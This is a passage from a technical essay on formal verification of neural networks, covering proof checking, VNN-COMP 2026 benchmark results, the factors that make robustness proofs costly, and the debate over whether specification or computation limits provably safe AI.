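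Proofs for larger networks can be checked in the same way. Once the states of all ReLUs in a case are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear. By Farkas's lemma, if these constraints have no solution, some combination of them is an obvious contradiction, such as $0\ge1$. Finding the multipliers for this combination may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If a bug in the verifier produced a false proof, the check would reject it.

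The main drawback is size, because the proof must include a set of multipliers for every case that the verifier closed. Reluplex made 548,496 splits to prove property 6 of ACAS Xu, which leaves 548,497 cases. With about a thousand multipliers per case (a few for each of the 300 ReLUs) and eight bytes per multiplier, the file would be about 4.4 GB. The real file could be smaller because many multipliers would be zero, and a modern verifier with tighter bounds needs fewer cases. But larger networks need more multipliers per case, and hard instances can still need a great many cases.

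The checker also has to avoid rounding errors of its own. Exact fractions do this, but Murray found them prohibitively slow for computing Lipschitz constants of larger networks. Using 64-bit floating point and tracking the error gave Murray valid bounds orders of magnitude faster. A proof checker could do the same, but it would reject some correct proofs with very small margins.

VNN-COMP's organisers named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. Under such a rule, ACT would have had to submit 200 proofs for the ViT benchmark, and a checker could have accepted or rejected each one without a counterexample. The proof format would have to cover products and softmax as well as ReLUs, since fixing the ReLU states doesn't make a transformer linear. An accepted proof would apply only to the network in real arithmetic, so a bound like Murray's would still be needed to cover the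 network as it runs on a computer.

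## What determines the cost of a proof

The size of a checkable proof and the time it takes to find one both depend on how many cases the verifier had to close. The number of cases has little to do with the size of the network. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved every property of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while PyRAT, which came third, couldn't prove any property of a network with 275 parameters.

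### Size against results

The table lists eleven of the competition's benchmarks in order of size, except for the last, whose parameter counts the organisers don't give. The percentages include both proofs and counterexamples. Where time limits vary within a benchmark, the table gives the average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted inputs | Training | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
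| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | rings of drone states | certified | 27 s | 100% | 10% |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | box around paraphrases | adversarial | 20 s | 100% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | mostly wide regions | ordinary | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | all values from 0 to 1 | none (constructed) | 100 s | 100% | 89% |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | L∞ radius 1/255 | adversarial | 100 s | 61.5% | 35% |
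| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | L∞ radii 1 to 15 | ordinary, binary weights | 480 s | 80% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | ball around an image | certified | 100 s | 80% | 59.5% |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | – | 210 s | 99% | 98% |
| TLL | 17,000–67 million | 2 | a square | none (random) | 600 s | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one pixel, up to all | ordinary | 1,200 s | 100% | 83.3% |
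| Challenging Certified Training | – | 3,072 or more | L∞ radii 1/255 to 8/255 | certified | 360 s | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The parameter counts come from Ladner and colleagues. The CIFAR-100 count looks too low, since one of those networks has about 95 MB of weights, enough for 24 million parameters. Correcting it would not create a trend with network size, because α,β-CROWN solved every instance at both ends of the size range and did worst on transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

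The number of inputs is a better guide. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on the five benchmarks with at most 100 inputs. TLL makes the point most clearly, because its networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 instances. Among the benchmarks with thousands of inputs, the two with the highest rates, MetaRoom and VGG-16, include very small changes to the input. Some VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's neurons with little room to move. (The proposers of ViT, CIFAR-100 and Challenging Certified Training also selected for difficulty, which lowers those three rates.)

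The drone benchmark shows that few inputs and few parameters don't guarantee an easy proof. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any. In contrast, on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, because the first bounds were already tight enough.

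### From 36 years to a few minutes

Checking every on/off pattern of 50 unstable neurons, at a million patterns a second, would take 36 years.

Real searches visit far fewer patterns because one bound can rule out many at once. On property 6 of ACAS Xu, for example, Reluplex searched 50 levels deep but made only about as many splits as a full tree with 19 levels.

A simple model shows how much depends on the bounds. Suppose that after every split, the bounds close a fixed share $q$ of the new subproblems. Each open subproblem then leaves $2(1-q)$ open ones on average, so after $d$ levels there are

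$$\bigl(2(1-q)\bigr)^d.$$

| Share closed at each level | Open subproblems after 50 levels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,100,000,000,000,000 |
| 30% | 20 million |
| 35% | 500,000 |
| 40% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 1 |

In a real search, the share varies by level and usually rises as more neurons become fixed. But the model still explains why a modest improvement in the bounds can turn a timeout into a proof that takes seconds. It also explains why the number of unstable neurons is an imperfect predictor of proof time, since fifty unstable neurons that barely affect the output may need no splits.

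The choice of neuron matters for the same reason. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares three ways of choosing splits on the ACAS Xu networks, for properties that relate two runs of a network. It reports that the best one solved 67 instances, while the other two solved 9 and 12.

### Margin and radius

A verifier can stop as soon as its bound proves the property, so the computation required also depends on the margin, the distance by which the property holds. In the toy network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, where $y$ is 0 everywhere, interval arithmetic needed nine cases to prove $y\le0.2$. It would need 65 to prove $y\le0.02$ and 513 to prove $y\le0.002$.

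The effect is much stronger with more inputs. If a proof required cutting each of five input ranges into 64 pieces, there would be about a billion boxes. Small margins may partly explain why the drone benchmark is hard. Its properties require a certain measure of instability to fall at every step, and in some states it may fall only slightly.

A larger radius loosens the bounds and shrinks the margin. On one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 2,400 times as long to complete a proof at ten times the radius. But when the radius is large enough, the property becomes false, and an attack may find a counterexample in seconds. The hardest radii should therefore be close to the distance to the nearest counterexample, because the margin is almost zero just below that distance and counterexamples are scarce just above it.

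This may be why radius alone has a weak effect on the share of instances solved. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing an hour per query. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs and no pooling, α,β-CROWN solved 90% of the instances at an L∞ radius of 0.012 and an average of 84% over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. The average combines easier proofs at the small radii with harder proofs and more counterexamples at the large ones.

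### Neurons that jump

The activation function determines how quickly the bounds on a neuron's output tighten as the bounds on its input do. If a ReLU's input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the triangle around its graph has a height of $-lu/(u-l)$ at zero. For an input between −0.01 and 0.01, the height is 0.005, and halving the range halves the height.

The traffic-sign benchmark uses binarised networks, in which many neurons output only −1 or 1, depending on the sign of their input. For these neurons, the height at zero is 2 whenever the input range contains zero, however narrow the range is. Better bounds on earlier layers therefore don't help until they establish the input's sign. The next layer adds up many such outputs with weights of −1 or 1, so the uncertainty accumulates quickly.

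No tool proved any traffic-sign property in 2026, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, so at most nine properties were true. The benchmark consists of nine combinations of network and image, each tested at L∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one, so the nine unresolved instances are probably mostly those at radius 1. The lack of proofs therefore reflects the fragility of these networks more than the difficulty of verifying binarised networks in general.

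Finding the counterexamples also took work, because a sign function is flat on either side of its jump and so gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction to follow. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and PyRAT found one.

Whether smooth activation functions make verification harder or easier depends on the tool. In König's study, VeriNet solved 97% of the instances on MNIST networks with sigmoids and 72% on those with ReLUs, while α,β-CROWN solved 51% and 90%, respectively. The sigmoid and ReLU groups contain different networks, but both tools ran on both groups, so the opposite pattern must come from how the tools handle them.

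### The same function with more unstable neurons

Networks in different benchmarks differ in more than one way, so comparing benchmarks cannot isolate what makes a proof hard. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, comes closer to a controlled experiment because its rewritten networks compute the same functions as the originals and differ only in how they compute them.

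A single neuron shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so its bounds are exact. But for every $z$,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z)+2.$$

Replacing the neuron with the right-hand side leaves the output unchanged but creates two unstable neurons. Linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 then give an upper bound of $z+0.5$ instead of $z$. Repeating the replacement across a layer accumulates these errors.

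The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances but only 20 different properties and 104 networks. These counts are consistent with 20 original instances on four networks, plus five rewritten versions of each instance, each with its own network. The two tools that solved every instance, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, found 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. Both counts are multiples of six, as expected if an original instance and its five rewritten versions have the same answer.

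If rewriting made no difference to a tool, its number of proofs would also be a multiple of six. PyRAT proved 70, Bright 58, NNV 51, SuperSimple 28 and n2v 9, none of which is a multiple of six. If the grouping is right, each of these tools proved a property for one version of a network but failed to prove it for another version that computes the same function. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, because the rewritten instances have three times the original time limit. NeuralSAT proved 84 and ACT 90, both multiples of six, which is consistent with rewriting not affecting their results.

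A property can take a lot of computation to prove because of how the network represents its function. Parameter count reflects almost none of this effect, and the same would be true of any measure based only on the network's outputs.

### Logic formulas as networks

The hardness theorems about verification rest on a different kind of constructed network, and the SAT ReLU benchmark consists of such networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made them by generating 100 random 3-SAT formulas and encoding each as a network with one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

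One encoding that has the same number of neurons as Manino's works as follows. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause above, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p-r)$ outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided the inputs are all 0 or 1. To rule out values in between, each input $x$ also gets the penalty

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),$$

which is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive between them. Let the wrong class's score be 1 minus all the clause outputs and all the penalties, and let the correct class always score 1. The wrong class can tie with the correct one only at an assignment that makes every clause true. The network is therefore locally robust around the point where every input is ½, at an L∞ radius of ½, exactly when the formula has no solution.

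Finding a counterexample to local robustness is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for deciding local robustness on every ReLU network would also give a fast method for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no algorithm can decide all such questions in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-hardness for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired gaps in that proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

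The theorem also limits how short checkable proofs can be. A counterexample is short and quick to check, but unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short, quickly checkable proof in any format.

Even approximating the answer is hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the L1 distance to the nearest adversarial example within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ for a network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

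### What the theorems leave open

Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) nevertheless solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances in 2026. The largest formulas have 100 variables, which allow about $10^{30}$ assignments, and the time limit was 100 seconds. This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns how the difficulty of the worst instances grows with their size. Random formulas with 100 variables are easy for modern logic solvers, and evidently also for good verifiers when the formulas are rewritten as networks.

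The theorems don't explain the failures either, because the problem would still be NP-hard if α,β-CROWN had proved all 200 ViT instances. None of these results describes trained networks, and developers can choose which network to train. Certified training uses this freedom to find networks on which even interval bounds are tight. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) therefore recommends both training networks that are easier to verify and improving solvers. It calls scaling exact methods to about 100,000 ReLUs a triumph, given that the problem is NP-hard.

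Tools without a strong search did badly on the true SAT ReLU properties. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but no proofs, and ACT found one proof. The encoding above may explain this. When every input is ½, the triangle relaxation allows each clause neuron to output 0 and the two terms of each penalty to cancel. The bound on the wrong class's score is therefore at least 1 whether or not the formula has a solution, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately can prove any of these properties before it splits.

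SuperSimple never splits, yet it received credit for 31 proofs and incurred 14 penalties. If Manino's networks use this encoding, the best bound SuperSimple could compute was exactly on the threshold. A rounding error or an incorrect comparison could then have made it report both true and false properties as proved.

### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

The same weakness appears in ordinary networks. Consider the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as

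$$\max(x,y)=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x).$$

The true upper bound is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y+\tfrac12$, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Rearranging the neurons won't fix this for every input range. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network computes this kind of function in a form that single-neuron relaxations always analyse exactly.

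Their result concerns exact bounds, but a proof needs only a bound that is good enough. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) therefore measured how loose the bounds were on trained networks. Fast methods such as CROWN solve a simplified version of the relaxed problem. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the relaxed problem exactly, which didn't close much of the gap between the proven radii and those at which attacks succeed.

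Progress after 2019 fits this finding. Branch and bound and cutting planes, which α,β-CROWN combines, overcome the barrier, whereas running the same relaxation on faster hardware would not have. The barrier still applies to the first bound in every search, so it affects how much splitting a proof requires.

### Different tools fail on different instances

If difficulty depended only on the instance, stronger tools would solve every instance that weaker tools solve. König tested this with tools from about 2018 to 2022, at their default settings. Each row of the table covers 2,500 instances on ReLU networks without pooling, at a radius of 0.012.

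| Networks and tools | Best single tool | At least one tool | Every tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five tools on a processor core | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,913 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, five tools on a processor core | 915 (Neurify) | 972 | 0 |
| MNIST, three tools on a graphics processor | 2,247 (α,β-CROWN) | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10, three tools on a graphics processor | 2,332 (BaDNB) | 2,364 | 1,048 |

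König concludes that the best tools strongly complement each other. The last column supports this, but the practical gain over the best single tool is between 1% and 6%. On CIFAR-10, running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 instances, while running Neurify alone for an hour solved 915. The best tool also depends on the radius. On MNIST, Marabou did poorly at small radii but caught up with the other processor-based tools at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 instances that none of those tools could.

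Many of the failures were unrelated to how much computation a proof needs. On the CIFAR-10 networks, VeriNet left 1,659 instances unsolved. It timed out on only 59, ran out of memory on 200, and stopped with an error on the other 1,400, often because the software didn't support the network's structure. Extra memory helped nnenum only a little. With a 3 GB limit, it ran out of memory on 746 MNIST instances. With 30 GB, it still left 667 unsolved because it timed out.

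The CIFAR-10 rows also provide little evidence about proofs, because 2,262 of the 2,364 instances solved on graphics processors were counterexamples. In the 2026 competition, where developers tuned their tools, all the tools combined solved 39 of the 60 Challenging Certified Training instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN alone.

### Sharing work between proofs

Verifiers often repeat similar work, both within a search and across many queries on one network. Reusing some of it should make proofs cheaper.

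A verifier can use the branches it closes to shorten the rest of its search. If it finds that two of the splits in a closed branch were enough to cause the contradiction, say neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, it never has to examine that combination again. With the 0-or-1 variables of mixed-integer programming, the inequality $\delta_3+(1-\delta_7)\le1$ excludes the combination. This rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns, whereas a conflict that involves 20 neurons rules out about a millionth. NeuralSAT takes this technique from logic solvers, and α,β-CROWN derives cutting planes from its own branches.

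Sharing proofs across queries is harder. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study this for incomplete verifiers that check many changes to the same image. For example, a property may allow arbitrary changes to any three pixels. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, and even after grouping them, a verifier must check many similar queries.

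The method they study stores templates. A template is a box of values at some layer $k$ from which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right answer. If the bounds for a new query fit inside the box at layer $k$, the verifier can stop there. With $L$ equally expensive layers, and a share $\rho$ of queries that fit, the speed-up is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho\,(L-k)/L},$$

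before subtracting the time for building and checking templates. In a network with seven layers and a template after the second, the speed-up is 3.5 if every query fits and 1.17 if a fifth of them do.

Unstable neurons limit how many queries one template can replace. A template must contain every query it replaces, so any neuron that is unstable for one of those queries is unstable for the template too. Das and colleagues test networks with 200 neurons per layer. Ten queries, each with a different 20 unstable neurons in the same layer, would make that whole layer unstable, and the resulting box would probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of neurons that stay stable across all queries, and find that templates are very unlikely to help when this share is low. The share varies widely with the dataset, the training method and the type of change.

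The tool FastCert samples a few queries to decide whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier template method. Templates save only part of the time for each query. They don't reduce the number of cases branch and bound has to work through in a hard proof, and those cases take up most of its time.

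## The argument over specification and computation

Reducing the computation a proof needs only helps if someone can state what to prove. Some researchers think that stating the property is the harder part of verifying AI systems, and others think that the main problem is the size of the networks. Local robustness can help separate the two problems because it can be stated in one line. It shows that computation is an obstacle even when the property is easy to state, but it can't show that computation is the larger obstacle.

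### The case for specification

Nobody has a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write that such a specification is very hard, if not impossible, to produce for tasks that mimic human perception. They find the goal of a whole vehicle easier to state. Their example is an automatic braking system that must stay more than a distance Δ from every obstacle while the car is moving:

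$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl[\text{car moving}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{car}},x_{\text{obstacle}})>\Delta\bigr].$$

The **G** means "at all times". This formula is exact, but it sets no separate requirement for the network that looks for obstacles.

Specification gets harder as systems become more general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems come with a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of failure. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. They ask how one would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could specify something measurable instead, but a system that optimises strongly for it may meet the specification and still do harm.

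In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) expects AI to help with proving, but argues that many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. He criticises, among others, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who argue in *Provably safe systems* that provable safety will soon be technically feasible. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. He writes that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. This example is only partly about specification, because even with an agreed definition of the vague term "harmful", the simulation would be out of reach for lack of computation and data.

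In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) mostly criticize notation. In VNN-LIB, the format that VNN-COMP uses for properties, the one-line definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier. The format also had no formally defined meaning and could refer to only one network at a time. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks and nonlinear operations. These changes help people express properties they can already define, but they don't help them define "pedestrian".

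Some researchers try to generate specifications automatically. *AutoSpec* (2024) describes current verification as limited by the need for people to write specifications by hand. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from older algorithms that experts trust, for tasks such as choosing the quality of a video stream. This method works only for tasks that already have a trusted algorithm.

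### The case for computation

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Parameter count alone is a weak argument for this, since LipNeXt models have certificates at two billion parameters while α,β-CROWN fails on many queries about transformers with 70,000. His claim has better support for language models, where the strict proofs for GPT-2 stop at the first layer's attention.

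Hatfield-Dodds also says that a proof becomes "completely irrelevant" if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. Murray's experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, since he found false certificates at the intended radii only when an adversary had chosen the weights.

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provable safety, agrees about the size problem. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he writes that bounding the behaviour of transformers is unlikely to be practical. He wants to check their outputs instead.

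Few of these writers blame a single obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can show a world model matches reality, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that world models, specifications and verification at scale are all difficult.

### The inference from local robustness

The argument that computation is a separate obstacle has three premises:

1. Local robustness is fully specified once one has fixed the network, the input, the norm and the radius.
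2. Verifiers still leave some robustness queries undecided.
3. At least some of these failures are due to the cost of the computation.

If all three are true, a perfect specification is not always enough for a proof.

The first premise is true once someone has chosen a definition. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness by how far the output moves, requiring $\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\delta$, instead of by whether the class stays the same. Suppose a small change to an image moves the scores of two classes from 5 and 1 to 3 and 2.5. The class stays the same, but the output has moved by 2.5, which breaks the requirement if $\delta=1$. If the scores move from 1.01 and 1.00 to 1.00 and 1.01, the output has moved by only 0.014, but the class has changed. Both definitions are exact, and the verifier's specification is complete once someone has chosen one and said whether $f$ means the network in real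 arithmetic or the program that runs.

The timeouts in Kaulen's study are enough to support the second premise. The third premise needs more care because verifiers also fail for other reasons, such as the unsupported network structures in König's tests. Timeouts are better evidence than these other failures, especially when a later tool solves the same query. Reluplex timed out on property 7 of the aircraft networks in 2017, but newer tools settle the same property within seconds, so the obstacle in 2017 was the computation needed to decide it with the algorithms and hardware of the time.

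The conclusion therefore holds, but only as a claim that such cases exist. Other cases have the opposite problem. Two tools solved every instance of SafeNLP, but it is still unknown whether its boxes contain the sentences people will type, and a faster verifier can't resolve that.

### The ball as a proxy

The most common objection is that people want a classifier to give the same answer to images that look the same to a person, and robustness in an L∞ ball is only a stand-in for that.

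An L∞ ball only roughly matches the set of images that look like the original. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixels by the full 255/255, far outside a ball of radius 8/255. Large balls, on the other hand, include images that look very different. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image, so no classifier can be robust at that radius around both a cat and a dog, because it would have to give the grey image two labels.

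Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related gap. A specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but usually nobody has a precise definition of that set, so a small region around each training example is used instead. An unusual street scene may be far from all of these regions.

This objection limits the value of a robustness proof, but it doesn't affect the inference, which only needs an exact property. The ball is precise enough to test a verifier, even though researchers haven't settled whether it is the right property.

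A better property could still change the cost. Seshia and colleagues propose semantic robustness, which compares descriptions of scenes instead of pixels. If $R$ is a procedure that draws an image from a description $s$, the requirement is

$$s\approx s'\;\Rightarrow\;f(R(s))\approx f(R(s')).$$

The verifier now has to bound the drawing procedure as well as the network, which adds work. But the description might consist of a few numbers, such as a camera's position and angle, so the verifier could split their ranges as it does for the aircraft networks. The camera movements in the MetaRoom benchmark are tiny, though, which is a reason for some caution about this approach.

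*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network to represent a concept that nobody can specify formally. For example, one could require a driving network to slow down whenever the second network detects a stop sign. This property is exact, but it still holds if both networks miss the same sign. The proof must also cover both networks.

### Proving something smaller

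Developers can often avoid the hardest proofs, for example by training a network that is easy to verify. This weakens any claim that large networks are unverifiable in principle, but it also reduces accuracy, as with certified training and LipNeXt.

Another way is to replace the network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and his group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so the guarantee holds only if the code runs in place of the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds supports using verified software where it works, but doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

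The proof can also be about a small component that controls what the large network is allowed to do. Suppose the braking requirement has Δ = 2 metres, and the brakes act at once and slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs $20^2/(2\cdot8)=25$ metres to stop, so a monitor that brakes fully when a stationary obstacle is 27 metres ahead stops the car 2 metres away from it. At speed $v$, the monitor has to brake when the obstacle is $2+v^2/16$ metres ahead. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and works for a driving network of any size because it doesn't involve the network.

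But the monitor needs a distance measurement. If the measurement comes from a camera and a neural network, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor won't brake. The proof therefore assumes that the network detects pedestrians, which is the property nobody could specify. With a radar sensor, the proof would instead depend on an assumption about radar. Verifying only the monitor removes nearly all the computation, but it adds an assumption that someone must justify by other means.

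Omohundro's version for more general systems is a gatekeeper. The AI system can run any computation, but it must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the AI system has to find it. For DNA synthesis, he says, a safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only compare each request with the list. This needs an exact specification and very little computation, but the gatekeeper would also reject every harmless sequence that isn't on the list.

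He adds that he never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe for people. But his critics had some grounds for reading the proposal that way. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, give the example of an AI agent that can verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound.

The gatekeeper works only where someone can specify an acceptable output. A reader of Ammann's post asked how to write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. If that isn't possible, the gatekeeper would have to be limited to other tasks, and the reader asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks would make up.

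Ammann replies to doubts about world models that a model can be imprecise as long as it contains nothing false. Her example is a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature. Verifiers rely on the same idea when they bound neurons, and in both cases a true bound can be too loose to prove what is required. A limit of 50 proves that the temperature stays below 60 but not that it stays below 40, even if the real temperature never exceeds 30. Hatfield-Dodds commented that it is "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration. His request is reasonable because, with neural networks, sound bounds have been easy to get and tight ones have taken most of the work.

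### Richer properties

Robustness could also be a poor guide to how much computation it takes to verify other properties. Monotonicity, for example, might require that a higher income never gets a loan applicant a worse decision, all else equal. This property compares two inputs, which many specification languages couldn't express, according to *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024).

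A verifier can check a property that compares two runs of a network by using two copies of the network, as it does for global robustness. Seshia and colleagues write that such properties are in theory not much harder to verify. In practice, if one copy has $k$ unstable neurons, two copies can have $2k$, which raises the worst case from $2^k$ to $2^{2k}$ cases.

Monotonicity can also take much less computation to verify than local robustness. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower an output. Checking the signs of the weights then proves monotonicity for all inputs, however large the network is. This is another case where restricting the network makes the proof easier but limits what the network can learn.

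Verifying some fairness requirements takes more than a search for one counterexample. For example, a bank might have to approve the same share of applicants from each of two groups. Proving this requires the probability of approval in each group, and therefore a model of who applies. Such a property can make both the specification and the computation harder.

### Binding too and binding first

The robustness results establish that computation can still prevent a proof after the specification is complete, but they can't establish the stronger claim that computation stops people before specification does.

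A verifier that answered every exact question instantly would settle all of Kaulen's timeouts, but we still wouldn't know whether a classifier recognises pedestrians. A perfect formula for "looks the same to a person" would make robustness proofs far more useful, but today's verifiers would probably still time out on many of them. Whether specification or computation is the first obstacle depends on the task. Engineers could write down the properties of the aircraft networks in 2017, so computation was the main obstacle to proving them. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, we don't yet have a formal property for a verifier to check.

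Dickson is right that specification comes before computation, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder. The order does bias the evidence, because a property that nobody can write down never becomes a competition instance. Competition results can therefore include failures of computation but not of specification.

Specification will become the main obstacle for more tasks if AI systems get better at proving things faster than people get better at saying what to prove. ARIA (2025), a British research funding agency, stopped a planned machine-learning phase of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon by default. It moved the phase's £18 million to tools, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. According to the same document, the gatekeeper approach also faces a political obstacle because timely international agreement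 on using it has become less likely.
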